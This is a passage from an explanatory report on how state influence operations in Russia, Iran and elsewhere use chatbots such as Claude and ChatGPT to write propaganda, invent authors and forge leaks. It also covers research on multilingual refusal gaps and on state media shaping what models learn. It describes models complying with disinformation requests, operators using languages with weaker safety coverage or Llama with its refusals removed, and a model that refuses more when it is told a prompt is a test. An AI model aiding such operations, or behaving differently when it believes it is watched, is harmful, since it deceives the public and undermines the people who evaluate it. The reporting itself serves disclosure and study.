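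An espionage case in the same Anthropic report had no such check. An operator who knew no Arabic, and whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, tried to recruit people in Syria with access to Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted the messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they came in. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who reviewed the dialect and military vocabulary. The operator could not judge any of this, so the only review of Claude's work came from Claude itself.

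The "No Bell" articles on African politics drew on local grievances. Some accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to get round export controls. ChatGPT was also prompted for content about court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. Those prompts named the subject, so somebody had chosen it before ChatGPT wrote anything.

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, tried to automate this kind of adaptation with Claude. It used the model to rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different countries, and to add a political angle to stories that had none. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

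### Radio Lengo Songo

The most complete case comes from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, where Russian propaganda presents France as the enemy. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking user there who used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded by Wagner, and to draft its staff contracts. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, formerly Wagner's influence branch, and assessed that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023.

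The operator supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. Most of these read as if an ordinary Central African journalist had written them. Some were meant for the presidency's spokesperson or for the director of the Russian House, a cultural centre that also serves as a political hub. Most of the material Anthropic sampled favoured Russia, Wagner and the Central African government, and attacked France and the opposition. The operator exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse and copy their style. The operator also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, using original design files.

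Anthropic does not specify the languages of this output. French is the most likely, since Stanford Libraries lists the station's website as a French-language one. Much of the audience prefers Sango, the country's other official language, but it is not known whether Claude wrote any. Radio Ndeke Luka, an independent rival, broadcasts in both languages, and Fondation Hirondelle's *Radio Ndeke Luka* (2026) puts its audience share at 72 per cent.

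According to Anthropic, AI mainly added scale. It calls the account the operation's "production backbone" and argues that using a model as a newsdesk lets people with few resources run much larger operations than they could alone. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how much the station produced before and after it began using AI, so readers can only guess at the size of the gain.

The operator may not have needed help with French, and presumably used chatbots to work faster. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reproduces invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions to the two chatbots, at a little over €20 a month each. The investigators traced the subscriptions to Politology's coordinator in the country, who had lived in Lyon and Paris for years and ran a translation business in Paris until the end of 2025. Anthropic does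 not name the operator, but it credits a tip from the same investigators and describes much the same job, so the operator is probably this coordinator. OpenAI told the investigators that the coordinator's cluster of ChatGPT accounts was mainly used to translate and summarise press reviews about the country.

A local journalist named Yalike used to do similar work by hand. He describes it in Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*. Each morning he compiled press coverage of the Russians and the government, then wrote articles denying what critics had said. Newspapers in Bangui ran them without naming the sponsor, and each journalist who placed one received 10,000 CFA francs, about €15. Wagner had hired him in early 2020 for 500,000 francs a month, just over $800, according to ADF, the magazine of the US military's Africa Command.

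The two chatbot subscriptions together cost about a twentieth of that salary, and they cover the press review and the writing. They don't replace the rest of Yalike's work, which included knowing which journalists would take money and handing out thirty smartphones to young people who would share, like and comment on the stories.

Anthropic's disclosure led an opposition platform in the Central African Republic to call for an investigation within weeks, according to Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026).

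### Mistakes no local would make

Operators with access to good chatbots still publish some oddly worded text. An article on the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that Russian operators promoted, mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. The author meant the coalition of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens, which Germans call the *Ampelkoalition* after the colours of a traffic light. OpenAI established that its models had not produced the site's articles. It thinks someone drafted this one in a Slavic language and machine-translated it. An older translation program would explain why the word was left untranslated, though OpenAI does not name one.

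The same network included "American Observer", a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet and offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operators used ChatGPT to make the channel's profile picture, but the origin of the garbled phrase is unknown. They also had ChatGPT write comments and told it to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. OpenAI quotes no similar mistakes from those comments.

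The origin of the clumsy Japanese hashtag against Sanae Takaichi is also unknown. A more natural version later replaced it. One YouTube channel posted the same video with the old hashtag on 6 November and with the new one on 18 November, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the same operators had corrected it. The Chinese open-weight models mentioned in the team's reports could have made the mistake or fixed it.

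Only one of the faulty texts, a "No Bell" article on a Ghanaian news site, is known to have begun in a chatbot. ChatGPT's version was fine, but somebody then deleted the long dashes, probably to make the text look human, and garbled a sentence.

### Less widely spoken languages

Models learn from far more text in English than in Estonian or Nepali, so they might write badly in smaller languages. They might also refuse fewer harmful requests in those languages, because companies do most of their safety training in English.

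*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models, which wrote 17,280 texts in ten European languages. The prompts asked for texts for or against six disinformation narratives about politics and health, and varied the target audience and platform. Three other language models graded the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for acceptable language was 0.83 in English, 0.62 in German and 0.36 in Estonian. Outside English and German, almost a third of the texts contained meaningless or stray material.

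Those averages include some very weak models, which no serious operator would choose. The smallest Llama model scored 0.02 across the ten languages, while three newer models scored 0.90 or more and hardly ever refused. Macko's language-model graders may have been too generous, since they could miss a phrase that an Estonian would find strange. Even so, it seems an operator can mostly close the quality gap by downloading a better model.

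Refusal messages in Macko's data were more common in English (0.19) than in Hungarian (0.05), but half of the prompts asked for text against the disinformation. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) measured refusals more directly. They collected claims that fact-checkers had debunked in eight regions, wrote 440 requests for articles based on them, and translated every request into eight languages. Native speakers recorded whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had complied.

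GPT-4o and Llama generally complied least in English. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o wrote 77 per cent of the articles requested in English, 93 per cent of those requested in French and all of those requested in Urdu. Llama complied with more than 97 per cent of the requests in Nepali, whichever region they concerned. GPT-4o refused more often in Igbo, a Nigerian language, than in most other languages, perhaps because it had learned little Igbo.

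Compliance also varied with the country in the story. In a larger test of Llama alone, covering 195 countries, the model complied with about 66 per cent of requests about the United States and 82 per cent of those about Yemen. A language model labelled the answers.

Companies can also screen requests with a separate program before the model answers. One such filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 42.6 per cent of the English requests and 50.3 per cent of the Urdu ones, but 9.1 per cent of those in Igbo. The filter was weakest in Igbo, where GPT-4o itself was comparatively cautious, but it caught half of the Urdu requests, almost all of which GPT-4o would have granted.

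Other experiments do not show a simple decline outside English. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) found no meaningful difference between English, Spanish and Hindi in how often GPT models helped with disinformation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used harmful prompts of a more general kind in English and Indian languages, and the direction depended on the model:

| Model and situation | Refusals in English | Refusals in Kannada |
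|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, apparent real use | 71.9% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, apparent real use | 80.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, told it is a test | 91.5% | 88.9% |

Qwen's weakness in Kannada almost disappeared when the prompt stated that it was a test. A company that checks its model only under obvious test conditions could miss most of the problem. A high refusal rate can also mislead, because some models refuse prompts they cannot handle. In *IndicSafe* (2026), one Mistral model refused 61.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

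Refusals weaken in some languages, but which ones depends on the model, and an operator can try several. It is less clear how much operators gain from this. Khan and colleagues translated the whole request, whereas Rybar's staff asked in Russian for text in English or Spanish. GPT-4o wrote about three-quarters of the false stories about Cameroon requested in English, so an operator would have little reason to look for a language in which it refuses less. Both models that Khan and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

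### Contacts and airtime

Fluent text is now cheap, at least in large languages, and the chatbots used by the Russian network's coordinator cost a little over €40 a month. The rest of the work in Bangui is still expensive. In May 2024 the network set aside nearly $100,000, partly to run Radio Lengo Songo, according to leaked documents described in Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine*. It had also recruited hundreds of journalists in various countries to repeat its talking points, paying them up to $600 in Benin and $2,500 in Argentina.

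The operators in Bangui got airtime for their material on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian state training programme for foreign journalists. A chatbot could have written the offer, but someone in Bangui had to know whom to send it to and have something to trade.

Local material is also hard to generate remotely. On 29 May 2024, Radio Lengo Songo published a photograph of a tired-looking European man on a stool, with a headline about an American spy arrested in the town of Zémio. The story depended on a real arrest and on someone who could get the photograph. The man was a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation. Media across the region soon accused him of working for the CIA, as All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) recounts.

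The station also had listeners long before Claude wrote for it. Media Landscapes counts it among the most popular in Bangui. Anthropic put the operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, which rates from one to six how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Anthropic cited the daily broadcasts, Telegram channels and local outlets that carried the material. LKM, the French agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages on some seventy websites of its own. It reached only Category Two, and most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew hardly any response.

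## How do operators use chatbots to hide where a message comes from?

The KGB hid its role in the Soviet AIDS story behind an anonymous scientist, an Indian newspaper and a biologist's brochure. Operators who use chatbots still rely on the same kinds of cover. They invent authors, set up front organisations, forge documents and build websites that pass for local newspapers. The model's share of this work varies a lot, and it wrote almost nothing that the public read in some of the operations with the most elaborate covers.

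### Invented authors

In 2026 a small Florida newspaper ran an opinion column warning Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. Its supposed author, a freelance writer named Ervin B. Hoskins, was one of seven fictitious authors whom an Iran-based operation used to place almost 100 articles in online publications (Mina, 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*). His name also appeared in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. OpenAI exposed the operation on 8 October 2026 and called it "Bogus Bylines".

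The operators typed their instructions in Persian, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). They had ChatGPT check and revise articles, then write the cover letters to editors. They gave the invented authors names such as "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Michael Harrison" and mostly American biographies, and opened accounts for them on Facebook, Instagram, X and other networks. Since ChatGPT was revising existing text, the arguments probably came from the operators, although another model could have written the drafts.

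The total of nearly 100 includes republished pieces, so the number of separate articles is lower. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the pieces appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. That is roughly one article a month for each invented author. Alice Donovan pitched to CounterPunch about as often in 2016 and placed only one piece, so the Iranian personas may have had more success with editors, though it's hard to be sure without knowing how many of their pitches failed. Daily Kos also lets members publish their own posts, so a byline there doesn't prove that an editor was deceived.

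Iran Journal notes that "Michael Harrison" had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Articles under the seven names kept appearing until October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm. The link to the Iranian state is therefore inferred from the location and the message.

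"No Bell", an operation in which a user probably based in Russia wrote about African politics with ChatGPT, used the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin". The biography under his articles gave him a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a post at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI searched Norway's national research database and the Bergen university library and found no trace of him. The photograph that websites published as Godsin's also appeared on a Russian legal networking site, on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

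This user had ChatGPT do more of the writing than the Iranians did. The user asked it for long articles in the style of a human journalist and sometimes told it to leave out long dashes. Many of the articles appeared under Godsin's name. OpenAI counted 53 articles with his byline, one of them in South Africa's Sunday Independent, but did not trace them all to ChatGPT. One piece praised Russia's presence in the Central African Republic. Another accused a British organisation, Crisis Action, of fomenting protests in South Africa.

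A chatbot can write fluently in the voice of a political scientist, but a single email to Bergen would have exposed Godsin's false doctorate. The editors who ran Godsin's work either never sent one or published the work anyway.

### Front organisations

Operators can present many authors under one organisation's name, and some of those authors can be real people. The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the institute and were very likely based in Russia.

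OpenAI then checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Much of the site's content was therefore competent scholarship written for other publications. Some of the 34 articles were years old, and some had the wrong author. A Cambridge University Press article about the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor appeared under the name of a Nottingham professor who had not written it. The site credited a study of migration governance to an Australian professor of food science and took her photograph from an old conference page.

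The institute's own contribution was a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. Reports built on the index criticised France, Germany and the European Union, often in a polemical tone. According to one, France had been "opened like a safe" after ten years of Emmanuel Macron. According to another, Donald Trump arrived in Beijing with the world's highest sovereignty index and gave some of it away. The index made the institute's opinions look like measurements, and the copied research next to it suggested that they were the work of experts.

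The operators used ChatGPT mainly for publicity; OpenAI's models did not write the reports themselves. ChatGPT wrote posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram that linked to the institute's site. Some were posted under the institute's name and others from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users but posted little else. It also wrote replies to real Substack authors, usually asking them to follow the institute. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles for it. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia, so they may have been deceived as well.

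OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* pairs Bogus Bylines with a Russian operation in Latin America that the company named "Dark Clark". The operators controlled the Social Research Center, which described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Under the name "Mia Clark", they hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. It concluded that the researchers had worked in good faith and did not know their employer was Russian.

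It is unclear what Russia gained from this research. The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, and the Indian diaspora has little to do with Ukraine. The articles may have been meant to build a reputation for later use, like the devotional posts on the IRA's "Army of Jesus" page. Or the centre may have been useful mainly for hiring local people without raising questions. ChatGPT had a smaller role than either the researchers or Mia Clark. Bot Mutiny notes that the operators mostly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content.

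A front can also claim to have respectable partners. "Stop News", a Russian operation with an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok, appeared to have "information partnerships" with several British websites. OpenAI relied largely on these partnerships when it first assessed the operation's reach in October 2024. Later research by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign influence operations, and by independent investigators showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

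### Websites that rewrite the news

The Burke Institute copied articles word for word, so anyone who searched for a sentence could find the original. CopyCop, a Russian network of imitation news sites, uses a language model to rewrite articles before publishing them. The security company Recorded Future named the network in 2024. The network presented its sites as local newspapers, with titles such as *The Boston Times* and *The Chicago Crier*.

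The process needs few people. Software collects an article from a real outlet and passes it to a model with instructions about the slant. The model returns a new version, which the site publishes under an invented reporter's name. Some of the instructions became public because nobody removed them from the articles. In *A Bugatti car, a first lady and the fake stories aimed at Americans* (2024), BBC News quotes one instruction to take a conservative stance against Macron's liberal policies and to favour working-class French citizens. Recorded Future had counted more than 19,000 articles by the end of March 2024.

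John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who moved to Moscow, runs the sites and also ran DCWeekly. The US Treasury said in December 2024 that the GRU had paid for a network of at least 100 such sites, and for the server that ran the AI tools, through a Moscow organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future counted over 300 more sites set up in 2025, aimed at countries including Germany, France, Canada and the United States. It also found that the network had switched to versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the refusals removed. Dougan's team runs these on its own machines.

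Most of the rewritten articles are slanted accounts of real events. They make a site look busy and give visitors something to read besides the occasional invented story. These hoaxes come from an operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. Recorded Future uses the names CopyCop and Storm-1516 for the same network, while VIGINUM treats the CopyCop sites as one of several channels through which Storm-1516 spreads its hoaxes. VIGINUM's distinction is more useful here because the hoaxes require much more human work than the rewritten articles.

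VIGINUM's 2025 study of Storm-1516 covers 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. A typical operation begins with a video in which a supposed whistleblower or witness, who may be a paid actor or AI-generated, makes an accusation. A new or paid account posts the video, an obscure news site turns it into an article, and influencers link to the article as if a newspaper had discovered the story.

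In the summer of 2024 one of these stories accused Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, of buying a Bugatti sports car for €4.5 million. It appeared on *Vérité Cachée* ("hidden truth"), a French-language site little more than a week old. The evidence was an invoice and a video of a man who said he worked at the dealership. The dealership denied the sale and said the invoice was false. By then pro-Russian influencers had spread the story to a large audience in English.

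Some of these carriers work for money. Shortly before the 2024 US election, a video showed a man who said he had recently arrived from Haiti and was voting several times in Georgia. US intelligence agencies attributed the video to Russian influence actors, and researchers at Clemson University linked it to Storm-1516. The American influencer who posted it on X told CNN that a pro-Kremlin activist in Australia had paid him $100. That is less than Peace Data paid for an article, and it bought access to the influencer's existing followers.

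Smaller operations do something similar with Facebook pages. "No Bell" posted text written by ChatGPT on pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One of them, "Kenya Watchtower", had begun as "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators had acquired an existing page and renamed it. In Argentina, a network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest there, had six such pages. The operators used ChatGPT to write short items of general Argentine news for these pages and posted translated articles about Rudnev among them. OpenAI tied part of this network to a for-hire business in Pakistan and did not link it to any government.

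On 26 October 2025, a Russian-speaking user in the Rudnev network used ChatGPT to edit an article rebutting *Rolling Stone Argentina*'s reporting on Rudnev. The article appeared online the next day with a Spanish-sounding byline. Fake accounts then commented under the magazine's posts, accusing it of bad journalism, and some cited the article as the refutation.

### Forged leaks

Dark Clark used ChatGPT more directly to forge evidence. The operators had it create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of these circulated online, according to Antoniuk. At least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Denying a forgery also tells more people about it, but officials may have no better option once journalists ask.

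Besides a script, a fake recording needs a person or other software to speak it, and it has to reach people who will pass it on as a leak. The model makes the conversation or memorandum sound like what an official of that country would say, which used to require a forger who knew both the language and the bureaucracy. For instance, a chatbot would have corrected the grammar that gave away Secondary Infektion's anti-doping letter.

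The operators also claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Investigators had earlier linked both to Politology, the organisation active in Bangui. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. Lautman points out that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both, but BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* names Politology as the organiser without that doubt. OpenAI's caution seems right, because the operators also took credit for events they had no part in, so their claim to the dog collar story is weak evidence that it was theirs.

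### A school event in Lima

One Dark Clark story can be traced from a false email to newspapers on two continents. By their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima in May 2026 from an address purporting to be that of the regional education directorate. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era. Russian propaganda has long used Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state, and many Poles associate his movement with the massacre of Polish civilians in 1943.

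According to the operators' reports, some Peruvian schools followed the instructions, believing they came from their own authorities, and sent back photographs of their pupils at an event honouring a man whom many people regard as a fascist. The Peruvian press then ran stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America, and stories in the Polish press followed. Some of these stories included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

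This narrative laundering involved very little fiction. If the reports are accurate, the events took place and the photographs were genuine, so a school could have honestly confirmed its event to a journalist who called. Only the identity of whoever requested the event was false. The schools, the reporters and the politician each passed the story on without needing to know about Russia, and each step put more distance between the story and the email.

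Unlike the comments and articles, the story probably did not begin with a prompt. The operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit material, so it may have helped with the Spanish of the email, but nothing published so far establishes that. They certainly used ChatGPT in the last step, to write up their success for a superior. OpenAI confirmed that the Peruvian and Polish articles exist. The email, the number of schools that complied and the photographs are known only from reports by people who, in OpenAI's judgment, exaggerated their impact.

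### Does AI make laundering easier?

OpenAI believes that AI gave these operators greater scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability, The Jerusalem Post reports. But OpenAI also said, in a passage Antoniuk quotes, that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. Both statements can be true, because laundering consists of several jobs and a chatbot helps with only some of them.

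Chatbots help most where the cover consists of text. CopyCop could not have published thousands of rewritten articles in its first months without either a model or a large newsroom. The Iranian operators could pitch to English-language editors in English that did not give them away. Using a model saved only a modest amount of money, though. At Peace Data's rate of about $200 an article, a hundred commissioned pieces would have cost $20,000, which most governments can afford. The Iranian operators gained secrecy because, unlike Peace Data, they did not need freelancers who might become suspicious, although OpenAI had their prompts.

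The two front organisations weaken the general claim. Their operators had ChatGPT and could have filled both websites with generated research in a week. Instead, one organisation copied 34 of its 36 articles and the other hired people. Text that looks human-written to OpenAI's investigators could in principle have come from another company's chatbot. That is somewhat plausible for the Social Research Center, but not for the copied articles, because OpenAI found the originals.

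Copying costs even less than prompting, and the copied text comes with real footnotes and the work of real specialists. Hired researchers cost more than either, but they can interview people, and anyone who looks them up will find a real person with a career. A model can't provide a real personal history or a physical presence, which is also why Storm-1516 pays influencers and why the operators in Lima needed schools.

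Copying has the weakness that exposed Alice Donovan. A front organisation that rewrote stolen articles before posting them, as CopyCop does, would be harder to catch, and the rewriting would add almost no cost. The Burke Institute's operators had ChatGPT remove signs of Russian from their comments but left the copied scholarship unchanged.

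## Do chatbots learn state narratives from their training?

A chatbot can repeat a state narrative even when no operator has asked it to, because it was trained on text that a government wrote or told newspapers to print. Researchers have found signs of this in American chatbots, most clearly in answers about China. Chinese chatbots favour Beijing more strongly, and Chinese law gives their developers a further reason to ensure this.

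Most of the evidence on training comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in *Nature* in May and reports six connected studies. The researchers acknowledge that no single study settles the question, but they argue that state control of the media best explains the six sets of results together.

### From script to answer

In China the process can start with the Communist Party's Publicity Department, which writes some news articles and directs both party and commercial newspapers to run them. Websites then copy the articles, and people reuse their phrases. Automated programs called crawlers collect these pages along with the rest of the web. AI developers clean these collections, remove duplicates and train a model on what is left. The model has no reliable record of who wrote the text. When somebody asks a chatbot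 about China's political system, the answer may repeat the party's description of it in the chatbot's usual neutral tone.

When a chatbot answers from its training, readers have no byline to check. The origin of the Soviet AIDS story was also lost as it spread, but a delegate in Harare could at least see Jakob Segal's name on the brochure.

Governments want people to read their news, so they seldom charge for it, while many independent publishers now keep crawlers out. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the result in FineWeb, an open collection of web text for training models. They extracted 118 million articles by state media, which they define to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English-language articles they extracted, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013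 to 93 per cent in 2025.

That increase is less alarming than it sounds. The sharp rise since 2024 happened mainly because independent outlets blocked crawlers. Li and colleagues also applied 2025 labels to every year, so Voice of America and its sister stations count as controlled outlets throughout. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025.

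State media supply a larger share of the collection's pages in languages with little other text online: 17.8 per cent in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. These figures count the outlets of every government, and only 58.5 per cent of the Uyghur state media pages come from controlled outlets, so the shares do not measure the influence of Beijing or Minsk alone.

### State text in the training data

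In their first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, another open training collection, for text that the Chinese state had coordinated. They compared 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, looking for shared five-word sequences. Human readers generally suspected copying when the overlap passed a set threshold.

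More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total. The rate was much higher for documents on politics, and reached almost 24 per cent for those that mentioned plenary meetings of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other websites, where most of the laundering happens. A developer who blocked every official Chinese news site would therefore still collect most of this text. This spread across other sites also helps explain why Li and colleagues, who identified state media by web address, found that these outlets supplied just 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages.

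The 3.1 million documents outnumber CulturaX's pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, according to Waight and colleagues. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state text but not copies of Wikipedia text. When the researchers searched for copied text from both, state-coordinated articles still had twelve times as many matches as Wikipedia articles.

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, so the second study looked for indirect signs in their models. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. Five models from the two companies completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese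 web, although the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to guess.

If a model can finish such a phrase, the phrase was very probably in its training data. The test cannot show where the phrase came from, how much similar text the data contained, or whether any of this text affects the opinions the model expresses.

The researchers have since repeated several of the studies on newer models and published the results on their project website. Its page *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Some of this increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to four times as much, and counted a match anywhere in the answer. The increase is still plausible, because larger models generally memorise more.

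### Training a model on scripted news

Only the third study changed a model's training and measured the effect. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies further on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and from the same years, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy the same English-language training in how to answer questions, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers about China were more favourable to the government than those of the original Llama.

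If the extra documents had made no difference, the retrained model would have won about half of these comparisons. After 6,400 scripted articles it won almost 80 per cent. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the researchers asked each version in Chinese whether China is an autocracy:

| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | China is an autocratic country |
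| Other Chinese web pages | China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | Not an autocracy, but a "hybrid" system |
| Scripted news | Not an autocracy, but a democratic country that reflects "people's democracy" |

The versions differed only in their training documents, so the experiment shows that scripted news can cause the change. It also separates the effect of the scripts from the effects of Chinese text in general and even of other state-controlled news about the same events.

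The size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is much less certain. The scripted articles were the last Chinese text used to train the model, and text used late in training tends to have more influence. They were also not mixed with other Chinese documents, whereas CulturaX contains sixty other Chinese documents for every scripted article. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but it is closely related to the first model. They present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

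The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over most to Japanese, less to Korean, and to some extent to English. Models process text in small fragments, and Japanese shares many of these with Chinese because the two languages use many of the same characters. The difference between languages gave the researchers a way to look for the same effect in commercial chatbots, whose training they could not change. If state media had influenced a chatbot, the chatbot should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

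### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that readers could not tell the original language, and nine research assistants chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to China's government. On average, 75.3 per cent of them picked the answer originally given in Chinese. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, no better than chance.

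The researchers then used language models as judges to compare answers to 828 questions about six countries. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but their answers about Britain and the United States were not clearly more favourable in either language.

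Questions that researchers invent may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 real questions from Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

In the logs of ChatGPT use, half of a sample of political requests in Chinese asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30 per cent asked for information or an opinion. State phrasing from a chatbot could therefore appear in an essay that a student submits as their own.

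These comparisons show that the gap exists in products that millions of people use, but they cannot identify its cause, because ordinary people who write in Chinese may also view the Chinese government more favourably than people who write in English do. Based on the Llama experiment, state media probably contribute to the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

The researchers ran most of these tests in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old. *Model Audit*, on the project website, repeats the comparison with nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of DeepSeek. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. The new test leaves out any question that a model refused in either language, which removed almost a quarter of those put to Gemini. Still, the gap evidently remains after two years of better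 models and more safety training.

### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy could plausibly shape a model's training text in that language. The rule included countries such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, but excluded Russia and all the Arab countries. For each country, the researchers asked two GPT models and two Claude models roughly 134 questions about its leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language.

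The less free a country's press was, according to Reporters Without Borders' scores, the more using the national language shifted the models' answers in favour of its government. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the national language.

This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Norway in many other ways. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. It disappeared when they asked about China or the United States in the same 37 languages, so these languages do not simply make a chatbot more polite about governments. But people who live under a repressive government may also avoid criticising it online, and the study cannot separate their silence from the effect of official news.

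*Cross-National Audit* finds the same relationship in newer models. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third, so its result covers only the rest.

Chatbots that search the web show a similar tendency. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when users asked in a country's national language, 16.7 per cent of the chatbots' citations of that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0 per cent when users asked in English.

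### A side effect, so far

A government can influence chatbots without having thought about them. The Chinese state scripts news to influence Chinese readers, and did so before ChatGPT existed. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on chatbots has so far been indirect and unintentional. *Seeding*, by contrast, is publishing material so that chatbots will learn or retrieve it, as researchers suspect the Russian Pravda network of doing. Unintentional influence is also not an influence operation when nobody is trying to deceive the chatbot's users, even though they receive a state narrative whose origin they cannot see.

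The researchers mainly worry that governments will start deliberately influencing what chatbots learn, which they have so far done by accident. The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases consistently, and uses a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. If they are right, Turkmenistan's government could have more influence over chatbots' answers in Turkmen than Beijing has over their answers in Chinese, although far fewer people would read the Turkmen answers.

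### What Chinese law requires

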